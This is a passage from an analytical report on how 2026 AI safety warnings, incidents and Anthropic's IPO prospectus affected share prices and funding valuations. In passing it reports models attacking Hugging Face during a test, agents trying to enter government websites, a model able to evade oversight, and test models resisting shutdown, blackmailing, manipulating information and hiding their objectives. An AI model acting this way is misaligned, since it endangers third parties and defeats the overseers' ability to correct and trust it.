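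Gil Luria of the brokerage D.A. Davidson offered a more cynical interpretation, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage regulation, shape it and so prevent competition. If investors had agreed with him, the two companies' owners, including SoftBank, should have gained from the weekend's news. SoftBank's shares fell, but the listing and the company's debts make this a weak test of Luria's theory.

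### The following two weeks

On Tuesday 15 September the Nikkei closed at 63,484, nine points below Monday's close. Advantest lost another 3%, but Kioxia recovered 2.3% on news that it might raise at least $10 billion through an American listing, according to Business Standard's *Japanese stocks slip as investors eye rising yields and central bank meetings* (2026).

In New York, the companies that had gained together on Monday then moved in different directions. Asianet Newsable's *CRWD, PANW Stocks Extend AI-Fueled Rally As Cybersecurity Bets Outpace Software* reported that CrowdStrike rose about another 3.4% and Palo Alto Networks 0.3%, while Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit lost between 1.5% and 3%. The difference helps explain why security shares had risen in the first place. Slower AI progress would delay competition from AI for every software company, which fits Monday's shared gains. Security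 companies had a further reason to expect business, because analysts at Evercore argued that AI agents would let attackers work on a larger scale. However, Palo Alto's 0.3% gain is too small to distinguish it clearly from Adobe, and one day's trading is weak evidence.

Security companies led the Nasdaq 100 for the week, according to Asianet Newsable's *ZS, CRWD, PANW Stock In Focus*. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, said he was much less worried about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures with financial consequences. By then CrowdStrike's shares had doubled since the start of the year and Palo Alto's had gained 93%, but Zscaler's were still down 13%. Zscaler, the weakest performer of the three, had gained the most on Monday, which suggests that investors were as relieved about competition from AI as they were excited about new customers.

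By 28 September the AI-heavy Nikkei had more than recovered its losses. It closed that day at 65,878, according to News On Japan's *Nikkei Falls After Briefly Topping 67,000 as Chip Rally Fades*. That was 3.8% above its 14 September close, while the Topix gained only 1.3% over the same two weeks. The Nikkei had done about 1.5 percentage points worse than the Topix on the day of the sell-off but did about 2.4 points better afterwards, which suggests that any Japanese investors who had expected a long slowdown quickly changed their minds.

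### Incidents and pauses

Amodei's essay asked the whole industry to change course, while OpenAI's disclosures that summer concerned its own models and precautions. Around 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Deutscher gives two reasons, the attack and OpenAI's conclusion that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Detailed reports on the attack followed on 26 August.

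Stanciuc describes SoftBank's share price drop of as much as 13% on 14 September as the steepest since 17 July. SoftBank therefore fell less than that on every earlier trading day after OpenAI admitted the attack, including the sessions that followed the August pause and the 26 August reports. This gives only a loose upper limit on the response, since a fall of 8% on any of those days would also fit. The 17 July drop came several days before OpenAI took responsibility, so it can't have been a response to the admission.

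Investors may also have responded late. On 14 September Mint listed a series of security breaches by AI systems among the things weighing on SoftBank, and Baker of Morningstar mentioned examples of lost control. Amodei had cited the Hugging Face attack in his argument. An incident that looked like one company's embarrassment in July could have become a reason to expect regulation in September, once three competing chief executives agreed about it. An event study built around the July disclosure would miss this delayed response.

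OpenAI reported another, broader pause around 25 September, after its agents had tried to get into government websites. Monday 28 September was the first trading day after most of the press coverage. The Nikkei rose above 67,000 in the morning but closed 0.7% lower, which News On Japan attributed to investors taking profits. The morning rise doesn't suggest alarm, though dividend-related buying supported prices that day and the Nikkei had barely moved on 14 September either.

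In New York, news broke the same Monday that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests raised safety concerns, including cases in which the model could evade human oversight. Asianet Newsable's *PANW, CRWD, ZS Lead Nasdaq-100 Gains As Nvidia's AI Agent Safety Push* (2026) reported that Palo Alto rose 4.6%, Zscaler 3.3% and CrowdStrike 2.8% while technology shares in general were under pressure.

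The headline attributes part of this to Nvidia, which had announced open-source security controls for AI agents, with Palo Alto and CrowdStrike among more than 100 participating organisations. The brokerage BTIG had also raised its target price for Palo Alto's shares. Zscaler gained more than CrowdStrike, although Asianet Newsable doesn't name it among the participants, so the incidents may also have contributed. Palo Alto gained about a third as much as it did on 14 September, and Zscaler about a fifth as much.

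### Larger falls without any safety news

AI shares fell much further in October and November than they had in September, and confusing these episodes would overstate the essay's effect. SoftBank shares fell 30% in October. On 30 October the Nasdaq dropped about 3.5%, six times its loss on 14 September. Investors were worried about AI companies' spending and borrowing, and about Amazon's much larger than expected investment bill, according to International Business Times' *Nikkei Slips Below 63,100 as Kioxia Outlook and Wall Street Tech Rout*.

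SoftBank fell as much as 16.6% on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, according to NDTV Profit's *SoftBank's 16% Rout Puts Its $64.6 Billion OpenAI Bet Under The Scanner* (2026). International Business Times' *Nikkei Plunges 5%, Wipes Out 3,000 Points* linked the fall to doubts about returns on AI spending and to trouble at Nvidia. Five days later, SoftBank was again down about 16% at midday after falls in Nvidia and Anthropic, according to the German article *SoftBank Group Aktie Nikkei 225 Verlierer*.

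SoftBank's shares fell by 13% or more during trading on at least five days between 26 June and 25 November, or about once a month. Only one of those falls followed a call to slow down. An 11-point abnormal return would be statistically significant only if the share's typical daily departure from the market were below about 5.7%. It probably was, but not by much, because the share price ordinarily varied so widely.

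### Opposite responses to danger

Shares in Zscaler, SentinelOne and Palo Alto fell in April as investors absorbed the news about Mythos, and all three rose by more than 13% on 14 September. Anthropic was warning about dangerous AI both times, but its April warning implied that AI was advancing faster than people had thought, while its September warning implied that AI might advance more slowly. If investors had been trading on the danger itself, the shares should have moved the same way in April and September. The change of direction fits better with investors treating the warnings as information about the pace of AI.

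By the summer, many investors had also decided that AI would bring security companies more customers. That could explain some of September's gains, but not those of Adobe and Workday, which don't sell protection against hackers.

The share falls on Monday 14 September count against the claim that calls to slow down are marketing. Investors who hear such a call as a boast should buy the companies that profit from fast progress, but that day investors sold them. However, the marketing claim concerns demand for the developer, and a supplier can lose while the developer gains. What happened to Nvidia that day is evidence for both sides. Its shares fell 3.4% after Amodei's essay, and there were reports that it was in talks to invest up to $10 billion in his company, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*.

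## Private valuations before and after alarming disclosures

The share prices of Amazon and SoftBank reflect only indirectly what investors think of an AI developer. A private funding round prices the developer directly, and critics usually have that price in mind when they argue that developers profit from warnings. Judging by the dates alone, Marcus was right that Anthropic's valuation leapt after the Mythos warnings. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, before the Mythos announcement, and at $965 billion in May, after it.

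### How a funding round sets a price

In a private round, a company sells new shares to a small group of investors. One or two lead investors negotiate the price per share, and the others usually join on the same terms. That price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones, is the post-money valuation. Subtracting the new money gives the pre-money valuation, which is what the investors thought the company was worth before their cash arrived. In its Series G round in February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, so its pre-money valuation was $350 billion. The new investors got 7.9% of the company, and the valuation applied the price of their shares to the other 92%, which nobody traded at that price.

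The valuation is therefore set by the most eager buyers. An investor who thinks the company is worth half as much stays out, whereas on a stock exchange they could sell the shares or bet against them. Some investors also sell to the company. In November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. An investor that expects to get its money back through sales has less reason to negotiate a lower price.

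Funding rounds also take months. The financial news agency RTTNews reported that the November deal valued Anthropic at around $350 billion, according to a source close to the deal, and that the round wasn't final. Nearly three months later, Anthropic closed its Series G, which included part of the Microsoft and Nvidia money, at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion. If both figures describe the same price, nothing Anthropic disclosed between mid-November and mid-February changed it.

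The May round, Series H, seems to have gone the same way. The price may not have moved after the early talks. Techzine wrote that Anthropic had explored a $900 billion valuation some months earlier and that the final figure was higher. But the final $965 billion includes the $65 billion that investors put in, so the pre-money valuation was $900 billion.

An event study requires knowing when the price could first respond to the news. Funding rounds are announced in press releases, but investors may have agreed on the price long before the announcement, and they rarely disclose when. Researchers can at most compare valuations between rounds and check whether the developer's revenue explains the change.

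### Anthropic's four rounds

The valuations and the last three run rates in this table come from Anthropic's own announcements. The March 2025 announcement did not include a run rate, so that figure is based on VentureBeat's report of $1 billion in annualised revenue in December 2024 and growth of about 30% over the next two months. The last column lists only the disclosures that drew the most attention, because Anthropic also published a system card with each major model.

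| Round | Post-money valuation | Run rate | Multiple | Danger disclosures since the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, 3 March 2025 | $61.5 billion | about $1.3 billion | 47 | Starting point |
| Series F, 2 September 2025 | $183 billion | over $5 billion | 37 | Claude Opus 4's system card, with the blackmail test (May); *Agentic Misalignment* (June) |
| Series G, 12 February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 | Jack Clark's "deeply afraid" essay (October) |
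| Series H, 28 May 2026 | $965 billion | over $47 billion | 21 | Leaked Mythos draft (March); restricted release of Mythos Preview, its system card and the Alignment Risk Update (April) |

The growth in a valuation between two rounds is the growth in the run rate times the change in the multiple:

V₂ / V₁ = (R₂ / R₁) × (m₂ / m₁)

From February to May 2026, the valuation grew by a factor of 2.54 and the run rate by a factor of 3.36, so the multiple (valuation divided by run rate) fell to 0.76 times its February level.

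| Interval | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to September 2025 | × 3.0 | × 3.8 | −23% |
| September 2025 to February 2026 | × 2.1 | × 2.8 | −26% |
| February to May 2026 | × 2.5 | × 3.4 | −24% |

The multiple fell by about a quarter every time, including in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic issued the loudest warning in its history. That fall took three and a half months instead of five or six. If alarming disclosures made investors pay more for each dollar of revenue, the multiple should have held up best then. At 27 times the run rate, Anthropic would have been valued at about $1.28 trillion in May. Investors valued it at over $300 billion less, so the growth in revenue more than accounts for the leap that Marcus noticed. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, it had a fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion and a run rate of $81 billion, according to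 Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The multiple had fallen further, to about 19.

This refutes the prediction that the multiple would rise, but it doesn't prove that the disclosures had no effect. Without the Mythos warnings, the multiple might have fallen further. If it had fallen to 18, the valuation would have been about $846 billion, which would mean the warnings added nearly $120 billion. No one can observe what investors would have paid without the warnings. Multiples often shrink as a company grows, because it has less room left to grow, but Anthropic's revenue was also growing faster than before, which should have pushed the multiple up, so it isn't obvious how far the multiple would normally have fallen.

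The warnings could also have raised the run rate. If frightened companies signed up for Claude to check their software, the $47 billion would include their spending, and dividing the valuation by it would hide the warnings' effect. Only evidence about customers can show whether this happened.

### How far to trust the multiples

The table pairs each valuation with the run rate at the time of the announcement, although investors probably agreed on the price earlier, when revenue was lower. A stricter test uses the run rate on the date each price first surfaced. When the $350 billion figure came out in November 2025, the run rate was still below the $9 billion that Anthropic reached at the end of December, so the pre-money multiple was at least 39. The $900 billion price gives a higher multiple only if investors settled on it while the run rate was below about $23 billion. Anthropic had a run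 rate of $19 billion at the end of February and $30 billion by 6 April. If growth was steady, it passed $23 billion in mid-March, before the Mythos draft leaked. Fortune (2026) puts the December run rate at $10 billion instead of $9 billion, which would move the date to about 24 March, still two days before the leak. So the multiple may have risen after all, but only if investors chose the price before they heard of Mythos.

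The run rate is a generous measure. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the private-market data company PitchBook, estimated that Anthropic would book $35 billion to $44 billion in revenue in 2026, which values the company at 22 to 28 times revenue. Anthropic also counts everything customers pay for Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon, including the share those companies keep. Excluding that share, along with sales to its part-owners Amazon and Google, Rolfes put "real" revenue at perhaps $25 billion to $35 billion and the multiple at 28 to 39.

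Those corrections would raise the earlier multiples as well as May's, so they reverse the trend only if the run rate became more inflated after February. For May's multiple to match February's 27, the comparable run rate would have to be $35.6 billion, so about a quarter of the $47 billion would have to be inflation that February's $14 billion didn't contain. Sales through cloud companies may have grown faster than direct sales, but a change that large in under four months seems unlikely.

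Investors heard other news along with the warnings. Fortune reported Series H together with the release of Claude Opus 4.8 and a promise that Mythos would be widely released within weeks. By late May Anthropic was about to sell Mythos, and it's hard to believe investors saw it only as a danger.

### OpenAI's price after a pause

OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. Rolfes estimated its run rate at $25 billion to $33 billion, so the valuation was 26 to 34 times that. The Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's two training pauses and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release all came between the close of that round and the end of September.

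On 29 September Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money, up from the $1.2 trillion it had reported earlier. *OpenAI eyes raising $30 billion in funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, by Torrence, Ludlow and Ghaffary, links the demand to revenue. One person familiar with the deal said investors were driving the demand because OpenAI's revenue was growing strongly, and another said the run rate had risen 70% since July. The $200 billion increase looks at first like the best case for the marketing claim, because it came while the company was announcing that its models were hard to control. The sources may have wanted a high price, and they also said the talks were early and could change.

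By 23 October the price had changed, and the parties were discussing $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Technology shares had fallen that week after results from Meta and Tesla made investors worry about spending on AI. OpenAI received the first $11 billion on 6 November. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) says OpenAI had cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. By 12 November it had raised $15 billion, half of what it first sought, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

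The revenue multiple shows what happened more clearly than the valuation does. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $50 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of September. The multiple was therefore 28 at the $1.4 trillion OpenAI asked for and 25 at the $1.25 trillion it got, compared with 26 to 34 in March. The $50 billion is a net figure and may not be comparable with Rolfes' estimate, so the multiple could have fallen a little or a lot. Either way, the incidents don't seem to have raised it.

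The disclosures don't seem to have badly hurt OpenAI's valuation. Investors valued the company 47% higher than in March, despite the attack and the pauses. Someone who believes the disclosures work as marketing could argue that the valuation would have been lower without those displays of power, while a sceptic could answer that it would have been higher without the pauses. The reported reasons for the cut from $1.4 trillion concern AI spending and investors' appetite, not safety.

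Safety concerns help explain why the round took place. It was a bridge to cover the delay in OpenAI's listing, which Altman had attributed to those concerns. OpenAI's danger disclosures therefore led it to raise money privately that it would otherwise have sought on the stock exchange, which is different from increasing demand for its shares.

### Developers that publish less

If warnings raise valuations, developers that issue fewer of them should have lower valuations for the same revenue. Rolfes' June 2026 comparison allows a rough check. It includes Databricks, which mainly sells data software to businesses and has little reason to warn about its products, and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company founded by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist.

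| Company | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | $32 billion | none | undefined |
| xAI | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | 78 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | 26–34 |
| Databricks | $134 billion | $5.4 billion | 25 |
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |

Anthropic publishes more about the dangers of its models than any of the other developers and has the lowest multiple of revenue. The ranking mostly follows revenue, though, because companies with small sales tend to have large multiples. A fairer comparison is with Anthropic when it had xAI's revenue. Anthropic's run rate passed $3.2 billion some time between March and August 2025, while its multiple was falling from 47 to 37. xAI's multiple was about twice as high, although it had published nothing like the Claude 4 system card.

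The xAI figure is flawed, however, because no outside investor bargained over it. It is the value attributed to xAI when it merged with SpaceX, and Elon Musk ran both companies. The merged company was worth about $1.25 trillion according to Rolfes, and $1.8 trillion just before its June listing according to Lim (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*. Most of the business is rockets and satellite internet, so nobody can say how much of this 44% rise belongs to xAI. Musk has also warned about AI for years, and a critic could count those warnings as advertising for xAI.

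SSI's valuation could support either side of the debate over whether fear attracts investors. Investors valued the company at $32 billion when it had no revenue, and its name, Safe Superintelligence, implies that superintelligence might be unsafe. But SSI had published no alarming test results, and a famous founder can raise a lot of money in a boom with or without a warning.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the best example of a company that attracts money without making alarming disclosures like Anthropic's. Nairametrics reported in October 2026 that it was close to raising $12 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic raised in September 2025. Without a valuation or a run rate for DeepSeek, one can't compute a multiple, but the size of the round suggests that investors will back a developer with a strong model even if it doesn't regularly make such disclosures.

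Investors funded nearly all of these developers, which suggests that a developer doesn't need to disclose dangers to raise large sums. The disclosures may still have helped Anthropic. The comparison covers only five companies, one of them valued in a merger and one without sales, so it could miss almost any small effect.

### What investors said they were buying

Investors also give reasons, usually in the announcement of the round. The table shows how often three terms appear in the text of Anthropic's four announcements, excluding headlines and links.

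| Announcement | "Safety" | "Revenue" | "Coding" or "Claude Code" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Series E | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic, Series F | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Anthropic, Series G | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Anthropic, Series H | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 18 |

Most of the mentions of coding come from the Series G announcement, which describes the growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at length. The single use of "revenue" in the Series E announcement refers to a customer's revenue. Of the four mentions of safety, two describe research that the new money would pay for, and one is Anthropic's claim that its focus on safety, among other things, makes its models perform well and reliably. None of the announcements mentions blackmail, Mythos or any danger that a model might pose.

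Only one investor mentions safety. Choo Yong Cheen of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, said in February 2026 that Anthropic was "setting a new standard for safety, performance, and scale". GIC (2026) repeated this in its own statement and listed "a focus on safety" among the reasons for Anthropic's lead, along with its integrations with the big cloud providers. Divesh Makan of ICONIQ, which led Series F, spoke of "responsible AI" and called Claude reliable.

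The four announcements quote seven investors, and every one mentions business customers, adoption or commercial success. Philippe Laffont of Coatue, which led Series G with GIC, mentioned agentic coding (programming by AI agents). In Series H, seven weeks after the Mythos announcement, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter credited Claude's "latest advancements" with large-scale adoption, and Marc Stad of Dragoneer called recent progress "breathtaking". Reports about Mythos could have influenced either of them, but they could as easily have been thinking of Opus 4.6, which customers were already using.

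When investors praise safety, they mean that Anthropic is careful and that businesses can trust its models. Disclosing dangers could help build that reputation, because a company that reports its own faults looks honest. Critics describe almost the opposite response, in which investors hear that Claude is dangerous and want a share of the power. In GIC's account, investors hear that Anthropic is cautious and expect large companies to buy from it.

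Press releases are weak evidence of investors' motives, since Anthropic chose the quotations and anyone who invested because of a scary headline would be unlikely to admit it there. Rolfes' note for PitchBook is more useful because it is advice to investors on how to value the company. Rolfes scores AI companies on capital efficiency, quality of revenue, independence in computing, governance and how hard the business is to copy, but not on safety. Anthropic gets its best score, 9.2 out of 10, for quality of revenue. It gets 9.0 for being hard to copy, mainly because Claude Code has 54% of the market for coding tools in large companies. Rolfes calls Anthropic's legal duty to balance its mission against profit a "structural risk". Nearly all the events that would change Rolfes' opinion concern margins, revenue and who controls the votes.

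Rolfes' arithmetic also shows how a danger disclosure could lower a valuation. If shareholders want a return of 12% a year and cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030, as he assumes, $965 billion is a fair price only if Anthropic generates $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash in 2030. Lim quotes analysts who thought the risks in Anthropic's prospectus might make investors demand a higher return from AI companies in the near term, though James Ooi of the brokerage Tiger Brokers thought the openness would help in the long run. If investors wanted 13%, the same cash flow would be worth about 13% less, a loss of roughly $125 billion. A warning that raised the return investors required by one point would therefore have to raise expected cash flow by about 15% before shareholders were better off.

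## Anthropic's prospectus and stock market listing

Until the autumn of 2026, investors set a price for Anthropic only when it sold shares privately, a few times a year. On 26 October it published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), in which it had to describe the dangers of its models to potential investors. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, and from then on anyone could see how their price moved on days with safety news.

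### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, or 28%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250, according to an Associated Press report in Mint. Much of Anthropic's list is routine, such as the risks that the company might fail to keep its staff, run short of computing power or lose one of the few customers that bring in much of its revenue.

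Most of the coverage concerned one long sentence, which DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) prints in full. Anthropic wrote that people inside the company, as well as outside researchers and regulators, had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The concern applies if developers build and run such systems without proper safeguards, particularly if someone weaponises them or lets them act with a high degree of autonomy.

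Anthropic also told investors that in tests its own models had tried to resist shutdown and to conceal or manipulate information, and had shown "behavior resembling blackmail". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the models had become better at evading some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Claude also writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect its misalignment. Anthropic doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

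Anthropic expected safety incidents to hurt its business. It wrote that if its models developed too quickly for adequate safeguards, there could be more incidents, intervention by regulators and harm to its reputation. It added that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not at fault. Its investors therefore also had some exposure to accidents at other developers, such as OpenAI.

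Anthropic also listed its safety advocacy as a risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its public positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It might be at a disadvantage in government contracting or in visa decisions for its staff. The company was already in court with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It told investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay buying, but it didn't promise to change course.

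Shareholders would have little power to make it do so. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that contains the prospectus, the founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Investors who thought that safety would cost the company money could therefore learn before buying that they would be unable to outvote the founders on most matters.

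### Why a risk factor differs from a system card

American law requires a company selling shares to disclose its material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Shareholders can sue over a false statement or a misleading half-truth, but they will find it harder to win if the company warned them about what went wrong. This encourages companies to publish long lists of risks, and Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such lists are common.

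A system card contains test results, such as the 84% blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4, which a customer or competitor can compare with those of another model. A risk factor in a prospectus need only name a hazard and explain how it could hurt the business. Several of Anthropic's warnings, including one about AI progressing faster than the company can evaluate it, end with the phrase "could adversely affect our business", which the lawyers wrote for investors.

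### How companies usually disclose AI harms

Investors can judge Anthropic's risk factors better if they know what other companies include. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Two language models, both versions of Claude, sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. The main model agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. For the 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after, the researchers checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

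| | Warned before the incident | Did not warn before |
|---|---|---|
| Warned in the next filing | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Did not warn in the next filing | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

For half the incidents, companies never mentioned the type of risk involved. Filings mentioned it in 67% of cases involving system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of cases involving harms to society, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of harm that Alphabet had disclosed. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, a kind of harm that Alphabet had not disclosed. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm when it could lead to a lawsuit, a fine or lost revenue for them.

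Companies also rarely admit that a risk has become real. They reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and if they had warned of the risk before an incident, they mostly left the warning unchanged afterward or revised it only in general terms. The 50% figure may overstate their disclosure, since a vague sentence about AI can count as a warning.

Risk warnings can become less informative when most companies issue them. Cybersecurity research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' risk disclosures were once associated with later breaches. After the regulator issued guidance in 2011, companies disclosed the risk whether or not they were especially exposed, and the association weakened. The same may be happening with AI, which 72% of S&P 500 companies named as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023.

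Anthropic's prospectus differs from this pattern in some respects. The company described misbehaviour that its models had already shown in tests, and warned that AI could concentrate power and wealth and help authoritarian governments watch their citizens, subjects that other companies barely mention. However, Anthropic wasn't in the sample, and a company whose whole business is AI has more reason than Amazon or Apple to regard such harms as material.

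### Alarming or understated

Nolan called the list perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company trying to go public. Kenneth Goh of the brokerage UOB Kay Hian told Lim that he couldn't recall a major American prospectus warning that the company's own product might pose existential risks. He did remember other unusual disclosures, such as Uber's in 2019 that one of its self-driving cars had killed a pedestrian.

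Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, read the same document and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot". He noted that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

The sentence about existential risk supports Mowshowitz's point about the grammar. It begins "Concerns have been raised" and doesn't give Anthropic's own opinion, although Dario Amodei has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Nolan and Goh compared the filing with other companies' prospectuses, whereas Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. All three can be right, but Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for judging the marketing claim. If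 Anthropic's leaders believed that warnings of danger help sales, they should have emphasised the danger most when they were selling shares, but on Mowshowitz's reading they played it down.

Defenders of the marketing claim can reply that after years of warnings, Anthropic didn't need to repeat them, and that journalists put the one frightening sentence in their headlines for free. The Associated Press came close to this view when it wrote that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways the company's "main selling point". But it also reported that Anthropic courted business customers by emphasising how careful it is, which is a different pitch from emphasising danger.

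Anthropic also argued openly that its models are powerful. According to Mowshowitz, the core of its business plan is to have its models build better models, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, accused AI leaders of hypocrisy for warning in public that self-improving systems could cause extinction while boasting to investors that they are a "competitive advantage". But these statements to investors are also evidence that Anthropic didn't rely on fear to convey how capable its models are, since it could tell investors directly.

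Analysts disagreed about whether the disclosures would help the shares. Serena Lim of Phillip Securities Research expected them to attract regulators' attention and worry the public, but also to make the company more accountable and help investors assess risks that are hard to quantify. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that this was a governance problem rather than an "ordinary technology risk", because Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

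Some people with influence over the listing wanted to slow or stop it. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks "demand greater scrutiny" before they became bound up with the public markets. Six state financial officers also sent objections. David Sacks had said in September that the IPO should wait, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the company's direction. None of them prevented the listing, but a company using warnings of danger to sell its shares would be unlikely to want senators quoting its prospectus as a reason for delay.

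### Pricing and selling the shares

The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both rose on 26 October after weeks of decline, and Lim credited Anthropic's prospectus. It described hazards over 93 pages, but it also gave the first full look at Anthropic's accounts. These showed $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, which gave investors a better reason for optimism.

Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a digest of news reports. Investors ordered about seven times as many shares as were on offer. Anthropic then sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion.

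Orders of this kind overstate demand. Banks ration shares when an IPO is oversubscribed, so an investor who wants one million shares and expects to receive a seventh of an order will ask for seven million. If everyone did this, orders for seven times the shares on offer would represent just enough demand to sell them once. Some buyers also plan to sell on the first day. The price is better evidence of demand because investors paid it, and $83 was 12% above the middle of the original range.

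The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and dropped to about $97 within half an hour. They closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Bankers usually set the offer price below the expected trading price, so a first-day gain is normal. At the opening bell, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe, but neither the gain nor the slide can be traced to that promise.

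Anthropic's shares fell 9% on Friday in the worst market slide in more than a year. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* that the Nasdaq lost 5.3% and the S&P 500 3.7%. He cited doubts about the industry's spending on data centres and the previous week's resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Robert Pavlik of Dakota Wealth told Reuters that investors saw nothing inherently wrong with Anthropic but were sceptical of the market, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

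Analysts' opinions on the shares had little to do with danger either. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Sinks 10% On First Full-Day Of Trading Post Nasdaq Debut* reported that Seaport Research was neutral because Anthropic would need much faster growth to justify its valuation, and that William Blair recommended the shares for the company's efficiency and potential profits. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start* reported that Baird, which also recommended the shares, wrote that Anthropic embodied investors' boldest dreams and deepest fears. Baird based its forecast on companies adopting and spending more on AI in 2027.

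### Ten days of share prices

The table covers the first ten trading days. The closing prices for 20, 23 and 25 November are calculated from reported percentage changes.

| Date | Close | Change | Safety news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17.1% on the offer price | Amodei's promise at the opening bell |
| 20 November | about $88 | −9% | None in the market reports |
| 23 November | about $87.60 | about −1% | None in the market reports |
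| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% | Report that staff doubt unreleased models are safe to release |
| 25 November | about $82.80 | about +1% | None in the market reports |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | Hint of a breakthrough in code-breaking |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | Encryption rumours; delay to the next model |
| 1 December | $110.76 | +4.1% | Reviewers say encryption in use is safe |
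| 2 December | $111.78 | +0.9% | Companies urge a faster move to new encryption |
| 3 December | $121.04 | +8.3% | More coverage of the encryption advice |

Anthropic's shares had no earlier trading from which to estimate their beta. The best available substitute is to assume a beta of 1, subtract the Nasdaq's change from the share's, and compare the result with the share's other daily movements.

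### Staff doubts on 24 November

On the shares' fourth day of trading, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Axios cited more than two dozen sources, according to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026). Some researchers wanted to limit access to the models and others wanted to stop further training, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged the difficulty, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

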